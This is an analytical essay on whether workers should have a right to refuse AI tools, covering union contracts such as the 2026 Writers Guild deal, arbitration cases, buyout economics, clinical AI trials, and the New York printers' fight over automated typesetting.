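The Writers Guild kept its AI protections in 2026 without a strike, reaching a deal with the studios about four weeks before the old contract expired. Winning them in 2023 had taken a strike of nearly five months, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. The 2026 deal is modest evidence for the union view, since the studios did not find the protections burdensome enough to fight over. But that may be because the protections had not yet stopped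 them from doing anything they wanted to do.

Critics thought the new deal did too little. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) called the deal's summary "fairly light on language about artificial intelligence". In the text that the Writers Guild of America signed, the one substantive addition requires a company to notify the Guild if it is paid to license writers' scripts to an unaffiliated firm for training a commercial, public-facing AI system. The Guild may then ask for a meeting, which can cover payment to writers, but the company doesn't have to agree to any payment. The requirement doesn't apply to a studio that trains a model for its own internal use, and the addition doesn't cover deadlines, hiring, or AI drafts.

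A union has limited bargaining power and has to choose what to use it for. In 2026 the Writers Guild, whose health fund was in trouble, used most of its power to bargain for health care. The deal should bring the fund at least $321 million more over the contract's term. WGA East says the negotiators accepted a four-year contract, a year longer than usual, to get that money.

The longer term secures the right to refuse until May 2030, but it also fixes the wording until then. The article's examples of generative AI are ChatGPT, Llama, MidJourney and Dall-E, programs that people open to generate something. It is less clear how the right applies if a studio requires writers to use a shared script editor that also suggests dialogue. The studio could say that writers must use the editor but don't have to accept its suggestions. By 2030 the clause will be more than six years old, and most of the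 software it governs will probably be quite different from what its drafters had in mind.

### What other unions have won

Few other unions seem to have bargained for an individual right to refuse. Kresge (2025) reviewed over 500 union contracts for *Negotiating Tech*, an inventory from the Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and collected technology provisions from more than 175 of them. Many of these provisions cover technology in general, but Kresge told Technically in *Automation meets arbitration* that agreements are becoming more specific about how employers implement and use particular systems. The inventory shows what unions have won, but it is less useful for estimating how common each kind of clause is, because the contracts are not a random sample.

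A survey gives a better idea of that. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, asked 1,634 union members in early 2025 whether their contract required any of six things of employers that use electronic monitoring or automated tracking. An employer might have to:

- notify workers before introducing the tools
- explain how it will use the data
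- limit what it collects
- let workers see the data
- let them correct it
- let them dispute decisions based on it

About 38% reported at least one such requirement, most commonly notice. The survey covered tools that managers use on workers, not tools that workers use themselves, and it had no question about a right to refuse. It still suggests that unions mostly obtain rights to information and procedure. Close to half of the members didn't know their contract well enough to say whether it had such provisions, so the true share could be much higher, though workers can hardly use rights they don't know about.

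Contracts that deal with AI directly follow a similar pattern. CWA counts 58 NewsGuild contracts with AI language, fewer than the 85 to 90 that Axios reported, probably because CWA's count is older. At some Microsoft units, management must notify the union when AI affects its members' work. Nurses' unions and others have negotiated for notice of automated management tools and limits on them, according to Hertel-Fernandez. The table compares the Writers Guild's article with some of these agreements.

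| Agreement | What the employer must do | Individual right to refuse AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild and Hollywood studios | Disclose AI text, pay full minimum fees, and not require writers to use AI to write scripts | Yes, for writing scripts |
| Politico | Give 60 days' notice of tools that materially affect jobs, bargain over them, and keep human oversight of AI in newsgathering | None reported |
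| ZeniMax | Notify the union of new AI tools and negotiate | None reported |
| Other Microsoft units | Notify the union when AI affects members' work | None reported |
| Frontier Communications, California | Follow an agreed process for introducing AI tools | None reported |
| The podcast *Snap Judgment* | Respect limits on transferring creators' work to AI models | None reported |

Most of these clauses apply when an employer introduces a tool. Once the employer has given notice and bargained, an individual who still objects is in much the same position as before. A union could ask for an opt-out during bargaining, but the clause doesn't guarantee that it will ask or succeed.

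### Two arbitration cases

The dispute at Politico was over two AI products, one that posted live summaries of political events on the homepage and one that wrote policy reports for subscribers. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that the arbitrator found breaches of the contract with both products, because management gave no notice, did not bargain, and published the output without human editing. The summaries contained factual errors that nobody corrected. Most of these details come from the union, which had reason to present the ruling favorably. But management later agreed to withdraw both products, as the union announced in NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026), and that agreement supports the union's main claim.

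This is good evidence that a union can enforce an AI clause against an employer that has already invested in a tool. But the contract did not require the union's permission. Politico could perhaps have launched both products lawfully if it had given 60 days' notice, bargained in good faith and put an editor in charge of the output. The union got roughly what a veto would have given it because management skipped all three steps, and a union would have a harder time against a more careful employer.

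The arbitrator's comments on quality may also give unions a weaker case as the tools make fewer mistakes. He wrote that AI, "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". But the requirements of notice and bargaining apply however good the tools are.

Enforcement was also slow. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, the ruling came in November 2025, and the two sides then negotiated for months over the remedy. Arbitrators generally expect a worker who thinks an order breaks the contract to obey it first and file a grievance afterwards, with exceptions for things like danger to health. A reporter whose editor told her to use a tool that management had introduced improperly might therefore have had to use it for more than a year before she won. If she had refused in the meantime, she could have faced discipline for insubordination even though the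 union was right about the contract. An explicit opt-out right would change that by making the refusal itself lawful.

In the other case, the Ontario Public Service Employees Union failed to win a clause that would have obliged hospitals to notify it whenever they expected to use AI. It had asked for the clause in a new contract for 14,000 hospital employees in technical and support professions. Ontario law bars hospital workers from striking, so an arbitration board decides the terms when the two sides cannot agree. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that the board refused the clause in August 2026 because it considered the contract's existing article on technological change broad enough to cover AI.

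Politico's arbitrator applied a clause the parties had already signed, whereas the Ontario arbitration board was deciding what the contract should contain. Arbitrators who write contracts tend to be cautious about adding anything new, so a union that can arbitrate but cannot strike may find it hard to win a right it doesn't already have. The Ontario union's loss may be smaller than it looks, because the union can now cite the board's view that the old article covers AI. But the union asked only for notice, and it is hard to imagine this board granting an individual right to refuse, which would have been a much bigger request.

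The Canadian Union of Public Employees takes a more gradual approach. Its bargaining guide, which Canadian HR Reporter also describes, argues that no single AI clause can protect workers and advises local branches to add protections across the whole contract over several rounds of bargaining. It recommends, for example, stopping employers from contracting work out to AI. That seems sensible given the gaps in the Writers Guild's article, where the right to refuse would be fairly weak without the rules on pay and staffing.

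### How far union enforcement reaches

Even if union enforcement works well, it reaches only the 11.2% of American workers whom unions represent, and few of those work in software. If 38% of represented workers had one of the six provisions in Hertel-Fernandez's survey, they would make up a little over 4% of American workers. None of the six provisions is an opt-out right. He also found that the provisions were not concentrated in the sectors where workers report the most monitoring.

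Supporters of the union view mostly accept this and want the law to change. The Economic Policy Institute recommends the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership is sometimes not enough, and that bargaining across a whole sector can help. The Writers Guild's minimum fees give some support to that idea, because a union that set them at a single studio would risk pricing its employer out of the market.

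However, more union members would not necessarily mean more opt-out rights. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026) reports that unions in contract talks are prioritizing language against excessive surveillance and mass layoffs caused by AI. These priorities are reasonable, since losing a job is usually worse than having to use software you dislike. But they may leave little bargaining power for workers who would keep their jobs either way and don't want to use AI.

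Such a worker also depends on her union's judgment once a right exists. American law generally lets a union decide which grievances to take to arbitration, as long as it doesn't act arbitrarily, discriminate or act in bad faith. The union has to consider the cost of each case and the wishes of its other members, who may like the tool or care more about a pay raise. A union can protect refusers very well while many members share their objections. If most members come to use AI happily, the union will have little reason to spend money on the remaining refusers, even though they will need its help more than before. The printers' union held a much stronger collective veto over automated typesetting, and eventually traded it away with its members' interests in mind.

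## The view that refusal should be bought out or not protected

Many union leaders think workers who can refuse a technology should trade that power for something, as the printers eventually did. Many employers think workers should not have that power. Both groups expect the technology to arrive anyway and would rather settle the terms on which workers accept it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* similarly argues that the objective should not be to prevent all automation. It lists policies such as wage insurance, which supports workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, and transition funds that employers pay for.

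### The bargaining argument

Nevada's Culinary Union, which bargains for about 60,000 hotel, casino and other hospitality workers, has put a price on accepting automation. Its secretary-treasurer, Ted Pappageorge, says in The Nevada Independent's *In Vegas casino union dispute, balancing tech and a personal touch* that someone who loses a hotel job to technology after 20 years gets a $40,000 severance check, or $2,000 per year of service. Laid-off workers also get six more months of health and pension benefits, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *MGM workers cast 99 percent of votes for Culinary union contract*. Harry Bridges, who led the Pacific coast dockworkers, made a much larger bargain of this kind in 1960.

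The reasoning behind such deals draws heavily on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued, also in 1960, that people who can bargain easily will agree on whatever is worth most to them in total, whoever holds the legal right at the start. If an employer gains more from a machine than the workers lose, some payment will leave both sides better off than a refusal would.

Suppose a claims-processing firm wants to replace its five clerks with AI, which would save it $300,000 a year. The clerks would find other work, but they would earn $120,000 a year less in total. If they hold a collective veto, they should accept any annual payment above $120,000, and the firm should be willing to pay up to $300,000. A payment of $210,000, halfway between the two, would leave each side $90,000 a year better off than if the clerks had refused.

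Then rivals adopt AI and cut their prices, and the firm has to match them. At first the lower prices don't affect the bargain, because AI would still save $300,000 and the firm could survive without it. But once the price cuts cost the firm more than its profit, a refusal would close the firm, and the clerks would lose their jobs anyway.

| Revenue the firm has lost to price cuts | Least the clerks would accept | Most the firm would pay | Halfway |
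|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120,000 | $300,000 | $210,000 |
| $90,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 | $210,000 |
| $150,000 | $0 | $250,000 | $125,000 |
| $300,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

In this example, the price of consent holds up as long as the firm could manage without AI, then drops suddenly and keeps falling. By the time clerks feel their jobs are threatened, the price has probably already dropped. But it need not fall in every market. The economic model in *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023) predicts that automation will weaken workers if the unemployment it causes outweighs the opposing effect of capital's rising value.

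### What a buyout leaves out

The clerks bargain only over their own losses. If they all plan to retire within ten years, they will sell their veto for ten years of lost pay, even if the jobs would have lasted for thirty. The people who would have taken those jobs later have no say and get nothing. Job guarantees usually leave out future workers too. *The Social Impact of Generative LLM-Based AI* (2024) describes how a railroad union kept firemen on diesel trains, which had no fire to tend, and how the postal workers' union won a no-layoff clause as sorting machines arrived. A no-layoff clause protects current workers, but it doesn't require the employer to replace them when they leave.

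The bargain also affects policyholders, who benefit if the firm has clerks skilled enough to tell when the software has wrongly rejected a claim. The firm and the clerks have little reason to consider that benefit when they agree a price, and it may disappear along with the jobs.

Layoffs can also hurt other firms. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), laid-off workers spend less, and much of the lost business falls on firms other than their former employer. Each firm therefore automates more than the firms would choose collectively. The excess is proportional to (1 − 1/*N*)(*ℓ* − *λσ*), where *N* is the number of firms, *ℓ* measures the demand lost when a firm automates a task, *σ* is the severance per task, and *λ* is the share of severance that workers spend in the sector. If *ℓ* and *σ* are both $20,000 and workers spend half their severance in the sector, the excess is half what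 it would be without severance. It disappears only when spending from severance replaces all of the lost demand, which few severance deals would come close to doing.

Most buyouts also pay only for lost jobs, although a tool can make a job worse without ending it. Sherie Evans Earl, a cocktail server at the Mandalay Bay casino, told The Nevada Independent that a drink-dispensing machine called the Smartender sometimes takes up to ten minutes on large orders. By the time she reaches the casino floor, many of the guests have left, and she loses their tips. A severance clause doesn't compensate her for this because she still has her job.

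Finally, a single price suits some workers much better than others. In February 2025, about 300 union leaders and 80 managers at the health care company Kaiser Permanente met to discuss upcoming contract talks. Some participants feared losing their jobs to AI, while others already used it in their work, MIT Sloan (2026) reports. A payment that the second group would accept could be far too small for the first. Someone with a religious objection, like David Durman in Kentucky, may refuse any amount.

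### The interests of patients and clients

Some people argue that workers shouldn't be free to refuse a better tool, even for a price, because someone else bears the consequences. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who sees patients on her own, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says an AI tool that checks her work helped her recognize a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she says in a story from Michigan Public (2026). If she had opted out of the tool, the child might have gone home untreated.

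A trial in cardiology suggests that such cases could be common. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, had nine general cardiologists assess the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each case, one with help from an AI system called AMIE and one without. Specialists who didn't know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted ones and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones.

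If those figures held in practice, a cardiologist who declined the tool would make a significant error in about one more case in every nine. But the trial used past patients' records, so it measured the quality of written assessments, not whether patients got better. Several of the researchers work for Google, which developed AMIE. The cardiologists also reported that the system had probably made up something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases.

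A trial of the tool that Njeri used found no clear benefit to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favored the tool but was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Reviewers did rate the assisted clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly.

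Someone who opposes a right to refuse could argue that patients might have done better if the clinicians, who were free to ignore the tool's advice, had followed it more often. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert. They rated about 92% of its advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses to it unjustified. The tool also ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, so a repeat of the trial today might turn out differently.

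Requiring clinicians to follow the tool would also have dangers. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a similar tool in 2024. The tool made actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. In 118 cases, it fully removed a risk present in the clinician's original notes. Clinicians who had to follow every recommendation would have kept those benefits, but the harmful advice from all 115 cases would have entered the final notes.

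The case against refusal is strongest in breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists breast screening and colonoscopy as having the strongest evidence of benefit. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in a large Swedish trial, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. A woman who has a mammogram doesn't usually choose her radiologist or know how the radiologist works, so it is hard to see why the radiologist's dislike of software should outweigh her interest in having a cancer found.

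This reasoning justifies requiring professionals to look at a tool's advice where good trials show that doing so helps, but not requiring them to follow it, so it is compatible with a right to override. It also matters less when clients can choose for themselves. A company that wants its brochure translated with AI can hire a different translator, as long as the first one is open about how she works.

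### Refusing before trying

People may also refuse a tool out of habit or worry about how using it will look, and find out too late that they would have liked it. Barry Fieldman, a manager at the company that makes the Smartender, wrote that the company's technology often meets "resistance and skepticism" but makes jobs better and less mundane. A right to refuse could make it easier for workers to stick with a mistaken first impression.

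In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested whether worries about appearances lead people to use AI less than they should. He hired 450 American freelancers on the job platform Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. For each image, they chose a category and then saw a recommendation from an AI system that they knew was right 85% of the time. If it differed from their choice, they could switch. A human resources specialist would then score the workers, and 30% of them would be invited back at double the pay.

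Almog randomly varied whether the specialist saw only the accuracy of a worker's final answers or also how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers switched on 30.5% of images when this was private and 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy was also lower when switching was visible, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%, even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task.

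Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good track records made no difference. When Almog later asked returning workers to score one another, they penalized three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. The workers therefore had reason to fear being judged for following the AI, at least by people like themselves.

This is good evidence that people sometimes avoid AI for reasons unrelated to how well it works. But everyone in the experiment had already agreed to use the tool, and they kept using it for about a quarter of the images, so the experiment shows that people underuse a tool when others are watching, not that they refuse to try it. The obvious remedy is to keep managers from seeing how much each worker relies on AI, which doesn't require taking away anyone's right to refuse. The result also complicates the erosion argument, in which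 workers use AI to impress their managers, because these workers tried to make a good impression by using it less.

Experience can also turn people against a tool. Evans Earl and her colleagues were excited about the Smartender in 2019, before it arrived, but using it made them dislike it. An employer worried about hasty refusals could ask workers to try a tool for a month before they decide. This would keep workers from deciding on first impressions, and those with a considered objection could still refuse.

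### Management's responsibility and colleagues' workload

Employers object more directly that they answer for the results and so should choose the methods. If a hospital couldn't require nurses to use software that checks drug doses, it might still have to pay damages when a nurse who had declined it gave the wrong dose. Employers also say they need to change methods quickly. In *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026), Crystal Braunwarth of the British Columbia Federation of Labour says employers in the province have refused to negotiate over AI at all because "it's moving too fast". She replies that film workers there have had AI protections in their contracts for years.

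The objection is persuasive where mistakes are serious and nobody can spot them until it is too late, as with drug doses. Where a manager can check the finished work, she can set a standard for it and let workers decide how to meet it. A usage mandate based on how often staff query an AI system is hard to defend on these grounds, because it dictates the method without any check on whether the results are better.

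Refusal can also be unfair to colleagues. Suppose a team of ten must handle 1,300 cases a week, a target that assumes everyone uses AI and handles 130. Someone who works without it handles 100. If one person refuses, the other nine must each take on about three more cases, an increase of less than 3%. If five refuse, the other five must each handle 160, which is 23% more. Most people would probably accept the first increase but not the second.

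A manager could avoid this by lowering the team's target, but the firm or its customers would then bear the loss. She could also pay the refusers less, but the right would then fail one of the four tests of a stable right, that people who use it don't lose by doing so. If AI raises output, someone has to go without the extra output, and a right to refuse doesn't determine who. A contract that creates such a right should therefore probably specify how the employer will set workloads.

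### How a right to refuse can raise the price

Someone who accepts the bargaining argument may still want workers to have a right to refuse, because the right gives them something to sell. In the example, a claims firm whose clerks had no veto would still replace them with AI, but it would owe them nothing. With a veto, the clerks might get $210,000 a year. Coase's reasoning implies that the firm adopts AI either way and that the veto changes only who gets the gains.

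In 2026, the union at the South Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor tried to use its power in this way. The company plans to use humanoid robots called Atlas at its factory in the US state of Georgia from 2028, and later at other plants. Lee's *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (2026) reports that more than 86% of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike, and that their demands included guaranteed employment. They then struck for a combined 60 hours, according to IANS's *Hyundai Motor, labour union tentatively reach wage agreement* (2026).

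The settlement included higher pay, bonuses and shares. Hyundai also agreed to create 500 technical jobs at its Korean plants over two years and to keep the union informed about new technology, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026). Herald Economy's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) values the deal at 40.84 million won per worker, or roughly $29,500. About 62% of those who voted approved it.

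The union did not get what it had asked for on robots, because none of the reported terms guarantees anyone's employment. Much of the money may also have been unrelated to robots, since the union bargains over pay every year. The 500 jobs are better evidence that the union gained something from its power to stop production, because the two sides agreed on them to ease fears of job losses.

It is less clear that an opt-out right would raise the price this way. If the claims firm could replace its clerks one at a time, each could bargain over her own $60,000 share of the savings, and together they might still get $210,000. But a clerk who fears losing her job or doesn't know what her consent is worth may settle for far less. If the AI system were useful only if all five agreed, any one of them could hold out for most of the savings, and the deal might collapse.

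The actors' union SAG-AFTRA combines individual consent with collective bargaining. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told a union conference that its contracts require informed consent and fair compensation for digital replicas of performers, Bloomberg Government reports. An actor can refuse to be copied, and one who agrees doesn't have to negotiate alone over whether she gets paid. The same approach could work for AI tools, with a union setting a minimum payment for workers who agree to use them. However, the employer would then have a financial reason to prefer workers who agreed for less, or to hire people the contract didn't cover.

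## Printers and automated typesetting

American newspaper printers are a good test of whether a strong union can keep a veto over new machines. Their union, the International Typographical Union (ITU), dated from 1852, and at most big-city papers only its members handled type. For about a decade from 1963, its New York branch, Local 6, could stop publishers from setting type by computer. In 1974 the branch gave up that power in return for lifetime job guarantees. The power belonged to the union, so a printer who hated the new machines couldn't refuse them once the union had agreed.

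For about four centuries printers set type by hand, picking out metal letters one at a time and lining them up into words. The Linotype, which spread in the 1890s, had a keyboard and cast each line as a single strip of hot metal. After the Second World War some papers ran their Linotypes from punched paper tape, which a typist could prepare elsewhere. Photocomposition, or "cold type", replaced the metal with text on photographic film or paper, which printers cut into strips and pasted onto a page. Computers first helped divide text into lines, and later let newspapers turn a reporter's own typing into finished type.

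### The Linotype settlement

The ITU accepted the Linotype very early. Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, traces the union's policy to an 1888 resolution, when fewer than 100 typesetting machines were running in the United States and Canada. A year later the union ruled that only trained printers could operate them. Local branches accepted lower wages for members still learning, and several of the larger branches bought or rented machines for members to practice on.

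The union had good reason to worry. A Linotype operator could set about four times as much type in an hour as a printer working by hand. By January 1904 about 7,500 Linotypes were in use, many of them for more than one shift a day, and Barnett estimated that they could do the work of 36,000 hand typesetters. According to an 1895 report, 293 machines had cut the number of printers at 15 New York offices from 1,512 to 968. But cheaper typesetting led to bigger newspapers and more printed matter of all kinds. Printers and publishers generally thought that by 1900, newspapers that had installed Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers as they had before the machines arrived.

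In the ten largest cities, printers who learned to use typesetting machines earned slightly more for eight hours' work than hand compositors had earned for ten. More than 92% of the machine workers the union counted in 1904 were members.

Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, credited this to the union's strength. The economist John Commons agreed, and thought girls could have learned the Linotype in three months if the union hadn't kept them out. Barnett disagreed with both. Employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up, and non-union offices, which the union's rule didn't bind, hired printers too. A Linotype's output depended on the operator's skill, and almost everything a hand compositor knew was still useful at the keyboard. The rule therefore mostly required publishers to do what would have been profitable anyway, though Barnett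 acknowledged that fear of a boycott probably helped the union at some of the large newspapers.

Chicago's stonecutters took the opposite approach and in 1899 refused to work in any yard that used a planer, a machine for smoothing and shaping stone. Every planer in the city stood idle from June until after a building strike the following year. Several stonecutters' unions also tried to keep out stone planed elsewhere. By 1915 machines had probably driven half the country's stonecutters out of the trade, but Barnett doubted that a different policy would have saved many of their jobs. A planer did the work of seven or eight men, and demand for building stone did not grow because builders were turning to concrete and terra cotta. He thought unions could do a lot for the wages of workers who kept their jobs but very little to affect how many workers kept them.

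The Linotype settlement gave printers a right to operate the machine, which is nearly the opposite of a right to refuse it. Hand compositors who couldn't or wouldn't learn had to find other work in the printing office, move to a small town that had no Linotype yet, or leave the trade. Some formed partnerships that sold hand-set type for less than the union rate. The ITU's president warned that hand compositors would have to accept pay cuts of 40 to 60% to compete with the machine, and that almost any unskilled job would give them a better living than those wages.

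A union could try the same approach with AI where people with the old skill get clearly better results from the tool than novices. If novices do as well, an employer would have to pay extra for skill it didn't need, and Barnett's evidence suggests such a rule would be hard to keep.

### Setting the same type twice

The ITU was less accommodating about type that arrived ready-made. A newspaper that had set an advertisement could press it into a sheet of cardboard to make a mold, called a "mat". Other papers could cast the same advertisement from copies of the mat without employing anyone to set it. The union got publishers to agree that their own printers would reset such local advertisements, at regular pay, when they had time. People in the trade called this work "bogus". Newspapers rarely used the duplicates, and printers usually melted them down.

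Setting type that would only be melted down usually took up 2 to 5% of the printers' time and cost the New York Times about $150,000 a year, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. National Labor Relations Board* (1953). The Court called the practice wasteful but held that the union could lawfully insist on it, because the printers actually did the work. The ban Congress passed in 1947 applied to demanding pay for work that nobody did.

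Publishers had one reason to like the rule, since a paper that had paid to set an advertisement first knew that its competitors would bear a similar cost. Like the Writers Guild's pay rules for AI drafts, the resetting rule took away much of the saving from a new method without banning it. But studios can film what the writer produces, whereas the second setting of an advertisement had no use. The rule protected printers' hours without giving anyone a reason to want their work, and it made the union look bad. TIME's *Labor* (1963) called it "the worst sort of featherbedding", meaning pay for unnecessary work.

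### The New York veto

Freeman writes in *A Useful and Remunerative Job* that Local 6 had a "virtual veto" over automation even before it won a veto by striking. After the Second World War, publishers in other cities brought in new equipment and faced bitter strikes over it, while New York's publishers introduced little, and only after negotiating with the union.

Publishers were cautious because it was hard to publish a newspaper without printers. In the late 1940s they trained crews to use the VariTyper, a typewriter-like machine that could produce a paper's text during a strike. The ITU demanded control over the operators. TIME's *The Press* reports that the publishers refused because they had no other way to get through a printers' strike.

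On December 8, 1962, Local 6 went on strike over wages, benefits and automation. It wanted control over any automated typesetting machines the publishers might install. It struck some of the city's dailies, and the publishers of the others locked out their staff. The papers and the union settled after 114 days. The terms strictly limited the use of typesetting tape, banned layoffs resulting from it, and gave the printers a share of the savings.

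In 1965, New York Post publisher Dorothy Schiff spent weeks trying to install a computer that would make typesetting faster and cheaper. The printers' union, Local 6, insisted on half of what the computer saved in wages. TIME's *Unions* reports that Schiff gave up the computer because she refused to pay anything while the paper's finances were weak.

The union wanted half of the wage savings, which would be more than half of the net gain because a computer also costs money. Suppose a computer saved $200,000 a year in wages and cost $120,000 a year to rent and run (invented figures). The paper would be $80,000 better off before paying the union, but $20,000 worse off than with no computer after paying it $100,000. A smaller share, such as a fifth, would have left both sides better off. According to the bargaining argument, the two sides should have agreed on such a share, but at the Post they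 didn't. Schiff's objection to any payment at all suggests that the size of the share was not the only obstacle.

Printers also had less to lose than their colleagues if a newspaper failed, because commercial print shops could employ them. Reporters had no comparable alternative, and TIME reported that their union, the Newspaper Guild, was almost as worried by the printers' defiance as the publishers were. Yet the Guild wanted its own veto, and it struck the Times in 1965 after the paper refused. It settled 25 days later without one. The ITU's president had said that the Guild couldn't close a single newspaper by striking alone.

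Most office workers now facing AI are probably closer to the Guild's position than to the printers'. Still, the Guild's successor, the NewsGuild, won its case at Politico by enforcing a contract, without having to stop publication.

### The newspapers that closed

Four of New York's seven main dailies disappeared within about four years of the strike. The Mirror closed in October 1963. The Herald Tribune, the Journal-American and the World-Telegram and Sun merged in 1966, and the merged paper closed the following year.

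Writers differ over how much to blame the strike for the loss of the four papers. Sherman's *The Long Goodbye* (2012) says it "helped to kill" them. History of Information's *The International Typographical Union Local No. 6 Goes on Strike*, which draws on his article, says the strike killed all four. The papers lost more than $100 million in advertising and circulation, according to 6sqft's *How two 1960s strikes shaped NYC's newspaper culture forever*, and afterwards the Times and the Herald Tribune doubled their price to ten cents. Some readers had got used to television news and never came back.

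But some of the papers were already weak. During the strike, TIME reported that two of them, the Mirror and the Post, were in financial trouble. The Mirror closed, but the Post survived, perhaps partly because it broke with the other publishers and reopened about four weeks before the strike ended. TIME was hostile to Bertram Powers, the president of Local 6, but it also blamed the publishers, who had waited until almost the last moment to state their terms.

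The strike probably hastened the closure of four papers that were already struggling, but automation was only one cause of the strike, so the closures can't be attributed simply to the veto. Powers said during the strike that the most important issue was the new contract's expiration date. Most of the people harmed also had no say in the strike. Of roughly 20,000 newspaper employees who were out of work, only about 3,000 belonged to the printers' union.

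### What changed between 1965 and 1974

Printers lost most of their bargaining power once publishers could produce a newspaper without them. Many American papers switched to cold type in the 1960s, which gave New York's publishers working examples to copy.

Some printers elsewhere had tried refusing individually. When the Oakland Tribune introduced keyboards that punched tape for its Linotypes, the Linotype operators refused to switch. Kerth (2024) recounts in *Recalling the ITU* that the Tribune then won the right to train people from outside the trade, and hired her in 1962. Colleagues told her that the operators disliked the unfamiliar keyboard, but she thinks they were also resisting in the only way they could. The tape section grew and the Linotypes slowly disappeared. The operators moved to other jobs at the Tribune or to small print shops that still used the old equipment.

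This refusal is the closest example in the printers' history of individual workers opting out, although the account rests on one person's memory more than sixty years later. Kerth mentions no punishment for the refusers, but they couldn't keep the work they preferred. Their refusal also weakened the union's control over work on the new machine. In the 1890s, the union had secured control over Linotype work by getting its members to learn the machine. In Oakland, it limited the loss of control by recruiting Kerth and the other trainees at full union pay once they were fast enough.

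By 1973 Powers was worried about the new equipment. That September he went to a trade show disguised as an apprentice and asked a salesman whether a photocomposing machine was worthwhile. The salesman replied that it was worthwhile enough to make union printers irrelevant, according to History of Information's account of Sherman's article. The following May, printers at the Daily News started a slowdown. Management printed two million copies a day without them, then locked them out for 18 days.

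The printers had also lost their allies. Ten newspaper unions had stood together in 1962. Helen Zalph, a Daily News printer, recalled in a 1981 interview (History Matters, *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*) that members of other unions crossed the printers' picket lines in 1974 and some did the printers' work. She was afraid the printers might never get back in.

By then, publishers also had stronger reasons to cut costs. Under a 1970 agreement, printers' wages at the Times rose by 42% over three years as the paper's profits began to fall, according to *The Old 'Gray Lady' Gets a Face-Lifting*. Publishers could afford the union's veto when profits were healthy, but it had become much more expensive just as the union was losing its ability to stop the presses.

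### The 1974 contract

Local 6 still won remarkably good terms in exchange for its veto. Its members voted with white or black marbles and approved the contract with the Times and the Daily News by 1,009 to 41, as TIME's *The Press* reported that year. The contract ran for eleven years, but its job guarantees were for life. They covered 1,785 regular employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*.

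In return, management could automate as much as it liked. According to Freeman, it could also disregard seniority when it assigned or retrained printers, drop long-standing work rules, and let the workforce shrink as people left. Printers who agreed to retire got a $2,500 bonus, and every printer got six months' paid leave. The publishers refused to shorten the working week because they feared the other unions would ask for the same.

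It is puzzling that the Daily News promised to employ its printers for life if it could publish without them. We would expect workers to get less in return for their consent once their bargaining position had weakened, as in the example of the claims-processing firm. One possible explanation is that a job guarantee costs an employer less than it seems to.

Suppose a newspaper has 100 printers, would need only 40 with computers, and loses five each year. If it guarantees their jobs, it starts with 60 more printers than it needs, and this surplus shrinks by five a year until it is gone after 12 years. By then the newspaper has paid for 390 years of work it didn't need. It would avoid that expense if it defeated the union and laid off 60 people at once. But compared with keeping the veto and replacing everyone who leaves, the newspaper never pays more in wages, and it saves another five salaries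 each year until it saves 60. A publisher that expected a long and expensive strike might reasonably prefer the guarantee.

The example also helps explain the bonus. New York printers already earned about $7,500 a year in 1963, so a paper that paid a surplus printer $2,500 to retire a year early saved far more in wages than the bonus cost. As with most job guarantees, much of the burden fell on future workers. The paper in the example hires no new printers for 12 years.

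Competition may also have been weaker than it looked. Papers in other cities had cheaper typesetting, but few New Yorkers would have switched to them. The Times and the Daily News, which competed with each other, signed the same contract, so neither gained an advantage by holding out. An employer whose customers can easily buy from another city or country would probably offer its workers less for their consent.

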